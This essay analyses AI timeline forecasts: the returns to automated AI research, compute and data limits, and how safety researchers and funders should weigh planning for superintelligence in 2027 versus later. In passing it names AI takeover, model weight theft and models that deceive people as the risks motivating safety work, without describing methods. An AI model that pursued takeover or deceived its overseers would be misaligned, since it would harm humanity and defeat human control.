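When returns are above one, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of research, and progress speeds up. Progress fades if returns are below one, even though AI is doing all the work and the workforce is still growing. Returns can't stay above one forever, because software eventually runs into physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

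Chan and colleagues take their estimates from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three areas of AI research and got central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9. At the average of those estimates, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, about the current pace, progress becomes ten times as fast after 17 months, so a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks.

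The uncertainty is large enough to reverse the conclusion. Two of the three 90% intervals, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values at which progress fades. The third runs from 1.07 to 3.21. Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each area, a rough guide to how much research got done.

The 17-month figure also depends on estimates that imply, on average, that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) notes that economists normally assume the pace of progress less than doubles, because people duplicate each other's work. If the pace exactly doubles and $r$ stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months.

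A more serious problem is that computing power was also growing quickly in the years the historical data cover. Some of the progress that the estimates attribute to researchers came from extra chips, but the argument assumes a fixed stock of chips. Greenblatt's model gives labour a weight of 0.55 and experimental computing power a weight of 0.45. With those weights, if the two grew equally fast in the past, labour would account for only 55% of the progress. Ho and Whitfill's range of 1.2 to 1.9 would then fall to 0.66 to 1.05, almost all of it below the threshold.

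Other errors bias the estimates in the opposite direction. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better tools. They also treat a smarter AI as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, though a genius may do work that no number of mediocre researchers could. Returns above one are plausible, but the data don't make them much more likely than returns below one.

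### Computing power for experiments

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. An automated workforce could come up with far more ideas than the company has chips to test.

How much this would slow progress depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, better software lets them run more experiments on the same chips. If an experiment is only useful at a fixed fraction of the size of the biggest training run, it needs more compute as those runs grow. Better algorithms don't fix this, since they reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion. Chan and colleagues conclude from limited data that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion in this second case.

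They don't know which case is closer to the truth. Researchers already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and an automated workforce might get better at it. But some ideas help much only at large scale. The gains from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, grow from fairly small to large as training computation increases.

### Naam's case against a runaway process

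The futurist Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, "let alone run away". He says that ideas are getting harder to find, that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology.

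His chart of the loop's strength refers to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, who got a less pessimistic answer. They measured AI's abilities with Epoch's capabilities index. A one-point gain takes about 15% more software efficiency, which takes about 15% more research effort if returns are exactly one. The loop therefore sustains itself if each point makes research at least 15% more productive. If returns were 1.4, the threshold would be 11%.

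Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. If AI gave staff no useful help at the start and made them four times as productive by the end, as they reported in surveys, each point raised their productivity by about 9%. At that rate, the feedback loop was a little over half as strong as it needed to be. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate.

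In the same model, a loop 5 to 10 times too weak would mean that AI had made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points. Choosing between Naam's figure and theirs is therefore much the same as choosing whether to believe the surveys of Anthropic's staff or those of OpenAI's.

A loop can fall well short of sustaining itself and still matter a great deal. If it has a fraction $x$ of the strength it needs, it multiplies the long-run rate of software progress by at least

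$$\frac{1}{1-x}$$

provided chips and staff keep growing as before. With Naam's figures, this is only 1.1 to 1.25. At just over half the required strength, it is more than 2. The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic is therefore consistent with a loop that would die down if the company stopped adding chips and people.

One of Naam's arguments in September was that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's report five weeks later weakened that argument considerably. A separate problem with his estimate is that the data describe AI working alongside people. The loop gets stronger as AI takes over more of the research, and companies are quickly giving it more to do. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

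AI might take over only the easy parts of AI research. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one. Making that step a hundred times cheaper doesn't quite double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" like this, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI learns to improve the other step. To people inside the company, the start of a growth spurt would look the same as the start of an intelligence explosion.

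### Time to retrain

Many discoveries help only once a company has trained a new model with them, and a large training run can take three months or more. In the example where progress becomes ten times as fast in 17 months, the third doubling takes less than three months and the ninth takes about two weeks. The models researchers were working with would therefore lack several of the latest discoveries.

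Under the same assumptions, if every improvement had to wait for a three-month training run before it helped with research, the tenfold speed-up would take roughly 27 months. This is probably an overestimate, because companies can improve an existing model without starting again and can use better algorithms to shorten training.

Ord analyses the general case, calling the time each cycle of the loop takes the "generation time". In the simplest models, AI's abilities become infinite by some fixed date, but this can't happen if generation time has a minimum. Abilities can still grow faster than exponentially, since each new generation may improve on the last by more than the one before it did. Retraining therefore slows takeoff but doesn't prevent it.

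Lifland and colleagues added retraining to their model in August 2026, which made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead suspected other delays that nobody had thought of, and gave a 25% chance that something would prevent a takeoff of less than six months. Lifland and colleagues' model also doesn't account for AI speeding up chip design and production, which could make takeoff faster.

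### Whether skill at AI research carries over

Even a loop strong enough to sustain itself might only make AI better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow abilities feed back into the loop, so they could improve faster and faster while the broad ones barely changed.

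According to Tadepalli, many people with later dates expect this because work without clear right answers, such as management, may require data from outside the AI company, which better algorithms don't create. He finds the objection plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a side. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, takes the firmer position that automating AI research is not sufficient for superintelligence.

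AI is already much better at work that is easy to check than at work that isn't. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check is around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. The author had expected a factor of about four. Feedback also takes longer outside software. An AI can test a change to a training script in minutes, but a biologist may have to wait weeks for cells to grow. Human experts also can't easily show an AI how to do a job better than any human expert does it.

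In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agrees that current AI is narrow, since GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't replace his video editor. He replies that improvements in AI have spread widely before. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also turned out to be good at generating text and images. Companies developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and people now use them in many fields. He also thinks general ability can be measured, for example by how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen.

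Patel also helped run a study of what improved pre-training (the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text) between 2019 and 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better model designs did. But the data improved mainly because people got better at filtering text and generating artificial text. Machine-learning researchers can do that without expertise in other fields, so a SAR presumably could too.

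This answers part of the objection. It is good evidence that a SAR could improve pre-training by itself, but pre-training starts from public text that covers nearly every subject. Filtering can't recover what nobody wrote down, such as the hundreds of small judgements a good manager makes during a year-long project.

Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that after 2028 the supply of text data from the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress.

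A SAR might get around the shortage by inventing AI that learns from far fewer examples, as people do. Such an AI could learn a new job from a few weeks of experience, and most of the objection would no longer apply. Whether this would take a SAR two months or ten years is probably the biggest unknown in the argument, and no current measurement bears on it directly.

### Why forecasts bunch before 2030

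The yearly chance of reaching a milestone depends on how quickly companies are increasing the inputs to AI, and they can't keep up the present rates for long. Cunningham and colleagues collect the recent figures. The last column shows the result of another four years at those rates.

| Input | Growth per year | After four more years |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at leading AI companies | 2–3x | 16–81 times today's level |
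| World stock of AI chips | 3.3x | 119 times |
| Computation for the largest training runs | 4–5x | 256–625 times |

Epoch AI expects training runs to stop getting longer around 2027, because past a certain length a company does better to wait and start a shorter run with newer chips and algorithms. After that, training computation can only grow if companies use more or better chips. The next limit is a shortage of internet text, around 2028.

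Nobody can date the limits on money and power as precisely. Suppose spending on AI equals 1% of American GDP and doubles every year. After four years it equals 16%, nearly as much as all private investment in the country today, and after six years 64%. Spending growth would have to slow by about 2030 unless AI had already made the economy much larger. Local opposition, which led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, could bring the slowdown forward. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo already assumed that training computation and human staff would grow more slowly, which would slow progress before counting any help from AI.

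This gives forecasts their typical shape, with a cluster of probability in the next few years and a long tail. Suppose a forecaster thinks each tenfold increase in effective compute has a 20% chance of producing superintelligence. Training computation now grows about 4.5x a year and algorithms improve about 3x, so effective compute grows 13.5x, which gives a 22% chance each year. If computation and algorithms each improve only 1.5x a year after 2030, the yearly chance falls to 8%.

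Starting in January 2027, this forecaster's cumulative probability of superintelligence reaches 50% during 2029 and 64% by the end of 2030. The last 10% falls after about 2047. The probability is concentrated in 2029 because companies will be trying the most new things per year then, and the example gives no other reason to favor that year.

Automated research could break this pattern. If a SAR arrives before growth slows, AI can replace the scarce human researchers and progress may continue. But if AI is still slightly too weak when the money runs short, the last step could take a decade. People who disagree only slightly about how close AI is to a SAR can therefore forecast very different dates for superintelligence.

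### What a SAR in 2027 implies

Several people could agree that a SAR will exist at the end of 2027, that it will immediately make software progress four times as fast as it is today, and that superintelligence is five years of progress away at today's pace. Suppose they disagree only about the returns to research and whether improvements have to wait for retraining. With a fixed stock of chips, the same method as before gives them the following dates.

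| Assumption | Length of takeoff | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Returns of 1.4, no wait for retraining | 6 months | Mid-2028 |
| Returns of 1.4, three months to retrain | 10 months | Late 2028 |
| Returns of 1 | 15 months | Spring 2029 |
| Returns of 0.7 | 14 years | Late 2041 |

All three values for the returns fall within the widest of Ho and Whitfill's intervals. The last date is too late because companies would keep buying chips, though slower chip growth after 2030 would limit how much this sped up progress. Any time spent collecting data from other fields would add to the delay.

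Real forecasters differ in the same way. In their November forecasts, Lifland and colleagues put only months between a SAR and TED-AI. Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field soon after it matches the best AI researchers. Erdil could keep his 2040 median for full automation even if a SAR arrived next year, as long as he thought that the returns were below one or that the missing data would take a decade to collect.

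## Weighing plans for early arrival against plans for late arrival

Someone deciding what to do about AI risk doesn't have to settle whether Lifland's dates or Erdil's are right. They need to estimate how likely each date is, and how much good each of their options would do if AI arrived then. The second quantity is the option's leverage at that date. The value of a plan is the sum, over all the possible dates, of probability times leverage:

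$$V(\text{plan}) = \sum_t P(t)\,L(\text{plan}, t)$$

In this example with invented payoffs, Plan A is a quick project that helps most if superintelligence arrives soon, such as improving how a company monitors the AI it already has. Plan B is a slow project, such as training new researchers, and achieves nothing if superintelligence arrives before the training is finished.

| | AI arrives by the end of 2027 | AI arrives later |
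|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Plan B | 0 | 1.2 |

If the chance of early arrival is $p$, plan A is worth $0.5 + p$ and plan B is worth $1.2(1-p)$, so they are equal when $p$ is about 32%. A forecaster who puts the chance at 10% would do better with B (1.08 against 0.6), and one who puts it at 50% would do better with A (1.0 against 0.6). The better plan is not always the one for the more probable date. At 40%, AI will probably arrive late, but A is still worth more than B (0.9 against 0.72), because it is worth 1.5 more than B if AI arrives early and only 0.7 less if AI arrives late.

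Some disagreements about dates don't change which plan to choose. Members of the AI Futures Project put between 35% and 65% on TED-AI before 2028, and with these payoffs all of them should choose A. Choosing the wrong plan also loses little when the true chance is near the break-even point. At 30%, for example, A yields 0.80 and B yields 0.84.

The payoffs matter as much as the probabilities, and people usually know less about the payoffs. If some of plan B's trainees could do useful work within the year, raising B's payoff in the early case to 0.5, the break-even chance of early arrival would rise from 32% to 41%.

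### Whether to take a master's degree

*Timelines to what?*, from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving's newsletter Multiplier, considers a more realistic case. A student could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's in public policy, then be 40% more effective each year until the benefit runs out after 2036. If transformative AI were certain to arrive at the end of 2033, getting the degree and going straight to work would be equally good, since five years at 1.4 times the effectiveness equal seven years of ordinary work. If the arrival date is instead spread over a range of years, the degree is slightly better.

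The post then argues that the student should care about when people will make the most important decisions about AI, which could be before or after any particular milestone. Its figures come from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated by September 2028 but placed only 15% of the important decisions before 2029. The next step is to multiply each period's importance by a guess at leverage and rescale the results to add up to 100%.

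| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

In a simple version of the calculation, people influence only the decisions made while they are working. The scores here leave out the years after 2036, when the degree no longer matters. Using the first column of figures, the student scores 63 with the degree and 60 without it. Using the combined weights in the last column, the student scores 60 with the degree and 87 without it.

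The guess that leverage is three times as high before 2029 as it is later comes from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and Multiplier says the guess could be totally wrong. But in the simple version, the degree stops being worthwhile once leverage before 2029 is more than 1.2 times the later level, so the guess could be more than double the true figure and the degree would still not be worthwhile.

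### The case for favouring early dates

One more safety researcher adds a larger share of the total effort if superintelligence arrives in 2027 than if it arrives in 2040. Almost everyone who will work on safety before 2027 is already doing so. By 2040, many more people will have joined them, as will governments that now pay little attention.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned this argument into a model. Nobody knows how hard it is to make AI safe, even to within a factor of ten, so the model assumes that every doubling of the total effort adds the same amount to the chance of success. One extra unit of work is then worth less in proportion to the total that people will have done by the deadline. The value of work aimed at AI arriving soon ($S$), compared with work aimed at AI arriving later ($L$), is

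$$\frac{v_S}{v_L} = \frac{p_S}{p_L}\times\frac{n_S}{n_L}\times\frac{r_L}{r_S}$$

where $p$ is the probability of each case, $n$ is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, and $r$ is the total effort by the time AI arrives. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median guesses of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 for the three ratios, which multiply to 3.3. They thought AI was less than a quarter as likely to arrive soon as later, yet the model made work on the early case about three times as valuable.

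A second model assumes that work done today attracts more work, so that a 1% boost now is still a 1% boost decades later. Under that assumption, work on the late case is about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early case. Cotton-Barratt designed the two models to err in opposite directions and concluded only that both kinds of work were worth doing, with weak support for more effort on early arrival. The inputs came from five to eight people who disagreed widely. Their guesses for the ratio of total effort ranged from 1.4 to 30, and the lowest would reverse the first model's result.

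In 2015, "soon" meant within twenty years, or by 2035. The main argument then against working on plans for early AI was that early AI was unlikely. That argument is much weaker now that several forecasters give 2027 roughly even odds.

People also favour planning for early arrival because they think AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans, is more likely if AI arrives early. Less time to prepare and a faster takeoff are both reasons to expect this. But the higher risk is a reason to work on the early case only if extra work reduces risk more in that case than in the late one.

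*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) assumes that the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as preparation increases, so extra preparation achieves little when either failure or success is almost certain. On the paper's curve, the benefit of a small improvement is proportional to $Q(1-Q)$, where $Q$ is the current chance of success.

| | Chance of success if early | Chance of success if late | Where extra preparation helps more |
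|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 60% | 80% | Early, by 1.5 times |
| Pessimist | 10% | 30% | Late, by 2.3 times |

Both of these hypothetical people think early arrival is riskier by 20 percentage points, but they should draw opposite conclusions. The higher risk is a reason to focus on plans for early arrival for someone who expects things to go fairly well anyway, while a pessimist has more reason to focus on plans for late arrival.

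Starting with the early case also has a practical advantage, because people who planned for 2027 can turn to later dates if that year passes without powerful AI, while people who planned for 2035 can't go back and prepare for 2027. This argument is persuasive for work that can wait, but not for projects that take many years.

### The case for building up first

Toby Ord gave nearly the opposite advice in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. He compared planning far ahead to being nearsighted. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may learn later that the approach was wrong, that AI was not the main danger, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done nearer the time.

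Other work is worth more when people do it early. An hour spent persuading others to join the field might produce a hundred hours of their work later. People can use skills for longer if they acquire them sooner, and a field heading in the wrong direction wastes less effort if it corrects early. Some research also has to happen in sequence, though Ord was least sure how much this mattered. He concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly on growth, training and choosing a direction, and the decades after that mostly on research into specific risks.

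Ord's plan assumed that AI was decades away. He took his dates from an expert survey with medians of 2040 and 2050, which left 25 to 35 years. The decade he set aside for growth ended in 2024, so the plan leaves about three years for research if AI arrives at the end of 2027, and about five if it arrives at the end of 2029.

One reader objected at the time that a field needs real research to attract researchers, and that trying things teaches lessons that planning can't. Ord had partly allowed for this by making an exception for early research that helps the field grow. Another reader made a version of the neglectedness argument a year before Cotton-Barratt. A third replied that people who start early only use up the easy problems, so those who come later achieve less, which cancels out the gain. That is right if the later people start before AI arrives, but if AI arrives early, most of them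 never get to work on the problems.

Ord still thinks people neglect later dates. In January 2026, *Propose a debate topic* (Tremlett, 2026) invited suggestions for debates on a forum for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Ord replied that effective altruists should hedge against AI arriving early, but that their current effort was "less of a hedge and more of a full-on bet". His criticism did not extend to politicians or the public. Multiplier is less sure there is an imbalance, and suspects that the AI safety field already divides its effort roughly in line with the combined weights in the table above.

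Ord and Cotton-Barratt may both be right, because they are considering different work. Cotton-Barratt counts all the work done by the time AI arrives, which will always be less if AI arrives early. Ord is concerned with the work people are starting now. If every safety researcher planned for 2027 but AI came in 2035, there would still be eight more years of work, but the slow projects that needed to begin in 2026 would be missing.

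### What the saved future is worth

Most arguments about leverage compare how much people could reduce the risk of takeover at different dates. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) points out that these comparisons omit how good the future would be without a takeover. Preventing a takeover is worth more the better that future is, and how good it is may also depend on when AI arrives.

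Let $S$ be the chance of avoiding takeover and $V$ the value of the future if people do avoid it. There are then two ways to help:

$$\text{takeover impact} = \Delta S \times V \qquad\qquad \text{trajectory impact} = S \times \Delta V$$

Takeover impact comes from making a takeover less likely. Trajectory impact comes from improving the future if no takeover happens, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup.

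Forethought compares three dates for the full automation of AI research.

| | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | One of today's leading American companies | Probably the United States, perhaps a new company or a government project, possibly China | The United States or China, about equally likely |
| Takeoff | Fast and driven mostly by software | Probably slower | Probably slower still |
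| The world by then | Much as in early 2026 | Used to a decade of widespread AI | Has long had AI throughout the economy |

To estimate $V$, Mia and Will assumed that nearly all the value lies in futures close to the best possible one. They then broke the chance of reaching such a future into four steps, each conditional on no takeover and on success at the earlier steps.

| Step | Mia: 2027 | Mia: 2035 | Mia: 2045 | Will: 2027 | Will: 2035 | Will: 2045 |
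|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people seizing nearly everything is avoided | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as war or a pandemic | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people in power have good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| People reflect well and strike good bargains | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
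| Value of the future | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

(Mia's figures for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16. The correction narrows the gap between 2035 and 2045 but leaves 2035 ahead.)

The first row shows why the middle date does best. Mia gave the United States an 85% chance of a decisive advantage over every other country if AI arrives in 2027, and a 22% chance that a small group would then seize power there. She gave China a 10% chance of that advantage, and a 50% chance that a small group would then seize power in China. Together these make a 24% risk of a small group seizing power. By 2035, Mia expected the risk of a coup in the United States to have fallen to 10%, because takeoff would be slower and institutions better prepared. But she also expected China's chance of the advantage to have risen to 30%, so the total risk falls only to about 20%. By 2045, China's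 growing chance of the advantage outweighs the better preparation.

The future is worth 29% more if AI arrives in 2035 than in 2027 by Mia's figures, and 54% more by Will's. Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point if AI arrives in 2035 should therefore plan for 2027 only if they could cut the risk in that case by more than 1.29 points by Mia's figures, or 1.54 by Will's.

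These break-even points treat the two dates as equally likely, because Forethought deliberately left probabilities out. Under the decision rule, which includes probabilities, someone who thinks 2027 is twice as likely as 2035 needs only half as much risk reduction in the 2027 scenario to break even, or about 0.65 to 0.77 points.

Forethought suggests that researchers and policy specialists who already know the field and can start at once should probably focus on early dates, while funders who want to prevent takeover should focus on dates closer to 2035. Funders would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively before the end of 2027, because there is little time to start organisations or train people. A slower takeoff might also give them a long period in which to hire AI workers that are as capable as people and still under control.

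People working on trajectory impact should tentatively focus on later dates still, such as 2045. Their work matters only if there is no takeover, which Forethought thinks is more likely the later AI arrives. Forethought couldn't tell whether the trajectory would be easier to improve by then. People will understand the problems better and have more resources, but today's safety community has friends at the leading AI companies and would probably have less influence over a government project or a Chinese project.

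Mia and Will put little trust in their numbers. They at first expected the future to be better the later AI arrived, but changed their minds after considering how much China's prospects improve with time. They wrote that 2027 could easily have ranked first if they had used a slightly different model or done the same exercise on another day. They stand by the general point that $V$ belongs in the calculation.

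Their caution is justified, because the advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes mostly from the third and fourth rows. If those two rows were the same for both dates, the 2035 future would be worth only 4% more on Mia's figures and 6% more on Will's. Mia called the entries in both rows "illegible guesses", and Will was particularly unsure about the fourth. If the threefold leverage in Multiplier's example is even roughly right for takeover work, it also outweighs both break-even figures.

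### How fast to spend

A funder has to decide how much to spend each year, as well as which dates to plan for. Cook and Corlouer built a model of a single funder who controls all the money available for AI safety. The funder can invest it, pay for research, or buy influence over the companies developing AI. Cramming all the spending into one year is wasteful, because doubling a year's research budget adds only 23% to that year's progress. The funder picks the schedule that maximises

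$$U = \int_0^\infty p(t)\,Q(t)\,e^{-dt}\,dt$$

In this decision rule, $p(t)$ is the probability that superintelligence arrives at date $t$, and $Q(t)$ is the chance of success at that date. The last factor accounts for the roughly 2% chance each year of another disaster that would make the work pointless.

The table shows what share of its money the funder should spend each year from 2022 up to 2030. It gives a range where the write-up contains more than one figure.

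| Difficulty of making AI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Funders were spending at most 3% a year at the time, which was too little in every case. With a median arrival date of 2030 and medium difficulty, the best spending schedule did 39% better than spending a constant 4% a year. With a median of 2050, it did 12% better.

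The expected arrival date matters most when the problem is hard, because small sums achieve little on the flat bottom of the S-shaped curve. A funder starting there with decades to spare should let its money grow until it can afford to reach the steep part, but one that expects AI in 2030 doesn't have time to do this.

The model also tests betting on a date other than the most likely one. Saving for late arrival while expecting early arrival was rarely worthwhile. It made sense only if the chance of success was low at first, steep gains were within reach a few decades later, other disasters posed little danger, and influence either stayed affordable or didn't matter much. Spending quickly on the early case while expecting late arrival made sense if research was a poor substitute for influence and influence either faded fast or soon became expensive. In the model's central estimate, influence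 loses half its value every 2.8 years.

The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". More than half of the wealth that Cook and Corlouer attributed to effective altruists belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed a few weeks after they published. According to the model, a poorer funder should save more. They thought the model's biggest weakness was that it barely accounts for research paid for by others, which matters most if AI arrives late. The conclusion that funders were spending too slowly is more believable than any one percentage, because it held for every date and difficulty they tried.

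Advance warning helped a lot. If the funder learned the arrival date a year ahead and could spend a fifth of its money in that year, the chance of success rose by 56%. With six months' notice and a tenth of its money to spend in that time, the chance rose by 36%.

### From eight years' difference to two

Forethought's early and middle scenarios are set in 2027 and 2035, eight years apart, while many of the forecasts people now debate differ by only two years. Most of the conditions that differ between those two scenarios will have changed only a little by 2029. The leading companies will probably be much the same, and China will have had only two more years to build its own supply of advanced chips.

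If the value of the future rose at a steady rate between 2027 and 2035, it would be 7% higher in 2029 than in 2027 by Mia's figures and 11% higher by Will's. The real path may be uneven, but differences this small are well within the authors' uncertainty about their estimates.

Early dates also have less of an advantage in neglectedness when the dates compared are only two years apart. Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruist community at 10–25% a year. At those rates, total effort grows to 2.1 to 6 times its size in eight years, but only 1.2 to 1.6 times in two. On Cotton-Barratt's first model, an hour of work would therefore do 1.2 to 1.6 times as much good if AI arrived in 2027 as if it arrived in 2029. Multiplier's weights appear to imply a bigger difference because leverage drops threefold at the start of 2029, but that date is only the boundary the author chose between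 periods. If leverage fell smoothly from the middle of one period to the middle of the next, two years would change it by a factor of about 1.7.

These effects partly cancel, but together they modestly favour planning for 2027. Disagreement about probabilities matters more. The same small group has produced estimates of both 35% and 65% for the chance of TED-AI before 2028, and the odds at 65% are more than three times the odds at 35%.

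Learning the date to within two years may not be worth much to a funder choosing how fast to spend. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) extends the spending model to a funder unsure whether to believe a forecast with a median of 2027 or one with a median of 2039. A funder who goes from being almost sure of the later forecast to almost sure of the earlier one can raise its chance of success by about 40% by changing its spending. After the opposite change of mind, the gain is about 20%. If the funder shifts less than ten percentage points of belief from one forecast to the other, changing its spending gains almost nothing.

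A funder who gave the early forecast a 75% probability had an overall median of 2028, and one who gave it 50% had a median of 2030. The two-year difference in medians therefore came from a 25-point shift in belief. Such a shift is worth something, but probably much less than a complete change of mind. Cook did this work in 2022, when even the earlier median was more than four years away.

The time left to act changes far more than these averages do. In December 2026, the end of 2027 is about 13 months away and the end of 2029 about 37, so people have nearly three times as long to act before the later date. A training programme that takes 18 months to produce its first researchers can't help if superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027, but could help a good deal if it arrives at the end of 2029. The date matters much less for a researcher who can start useful work tomorrow.

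## What two extra years would change, action by action

If superintelligence arrives at the end of 2029 instead of the end of 2027, people get two more years to prepare, but the world they are preparing for also changes. This comparison assumes that AI progress is slower in every country. If only American companies slowed down, China could catch up, and some conclusions would be different.

### How the world would differ

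Donald Trump will still be president at the end of 2027, but by the end of 2029 his successor will have been in office for about eleven months. The current administration asks little of AI companies. Its terms at a White House meeting in September were to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making it binding.

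The effect of a change of president is unclear because nobody knows whether the next one will be stricter. A new administration needs months to fill posts and learn the subject, and superintelligence at the end of 2029 would arrive during its first year. But it could hardly demand much less than a voluntary accord, so people who think the present policy is far too weak have reason to expect a small gain.

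The benefit of two extra years is clearer for legislation. Congress can take several years to act. Arguing for faster legislation, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, warned that AI could go from a toy to a "country of geniuses" in that time (Amodei 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential*). At the end of November 2026, he was still only outlining what a federal law on advanced AI should contain (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). If Congress took two years to turn that outline into law, it would be a year too late for superintelligence at the end of 2027 but a year early for superintelligence at the end of 2029.

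Amodei previously wanted to begin with transparency laws, such as California's SB 53, and use what they revealed to write stricter ones later. *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, published in Transformer, called this plan "dangerously naive" if powerful AI was only one or two years away, as Amodei believed. A plan that needs two rounds of legislation has some chance of working by the end of 2029 and almost none by the end of 2027.

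International talks are at an earlier stage. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the two governments go further and write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI's abilities. Two more years would help here too, though the talks could easily fail to produce an agreement in that time.

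### China, chips and stolen models

How two more years would affect the contest with China depends on which American advantage one considers. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China but leads in research by only a few months, according to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026). Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts the lead in model capabilities at about seven months. In August, Sentinel's forecasters gave a 73% chance that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable by March 2027, defined as scoring at least 160 on Epoch's capabilities index.

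Extra time gives China a chance to narrow the gap in chips. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their AI were equally good. These figures imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power, so if China cut the ratio to 2 by the end of 2029, the American company's research would be only about 1.4 times as fast. Ord worries that American limits on chip exports may backfire by encouraging China to build its own industry, but in his Forethought essay China takes until 2035 to get ahead this way.

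Theft could happen much faster. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without paying to develop it. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) reports that in July a security start-up broke into OpenAI by taking control of two employee accounts. Skilled government hackers can presumably do the same. Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company trains a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights.

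Chinese companies can also train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. Better security for model weights does not prevent this. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reports that Chinese companies have used distillation to copy some of the advanced abilities of Claude and ChatGPT.

Two extra years would help the United States keep its lead if companies used them to improve security, because theft could wipe out the lead in a day, which China's chip industry can't do. If companies left their security as it is, the extra time would mostly give thieves more opportunities.

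### Alignment research, and AI's help with it

Two more years of alignment research would reduce the danger, but experts disagree about how much. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He saw little point in slowing down in 2023, when AI models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. Studying their alignment then would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can now study models that do misbehave in these ways.

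Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, and that getting the risk very low would take many years. Amodei and Lifland could both be right, since a risk can fall a lot and still not be very low. But if Lifland is right, two years might help less than Amodei hopes, because researchers would still be on the flat bottom of Cook and Corlouer's S-shaped curve.

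There is also a small argument for the earlier date. Today's models learn first from human writing, which gives them a good understanding of human values, and Forethought suggests that this may make them unusually easy to align. The longer superintelligence takes, the more likely companies are to have switched to another kind of AI that lacks this advantage. A switch within two years is possible, but much less likely than one within ten.

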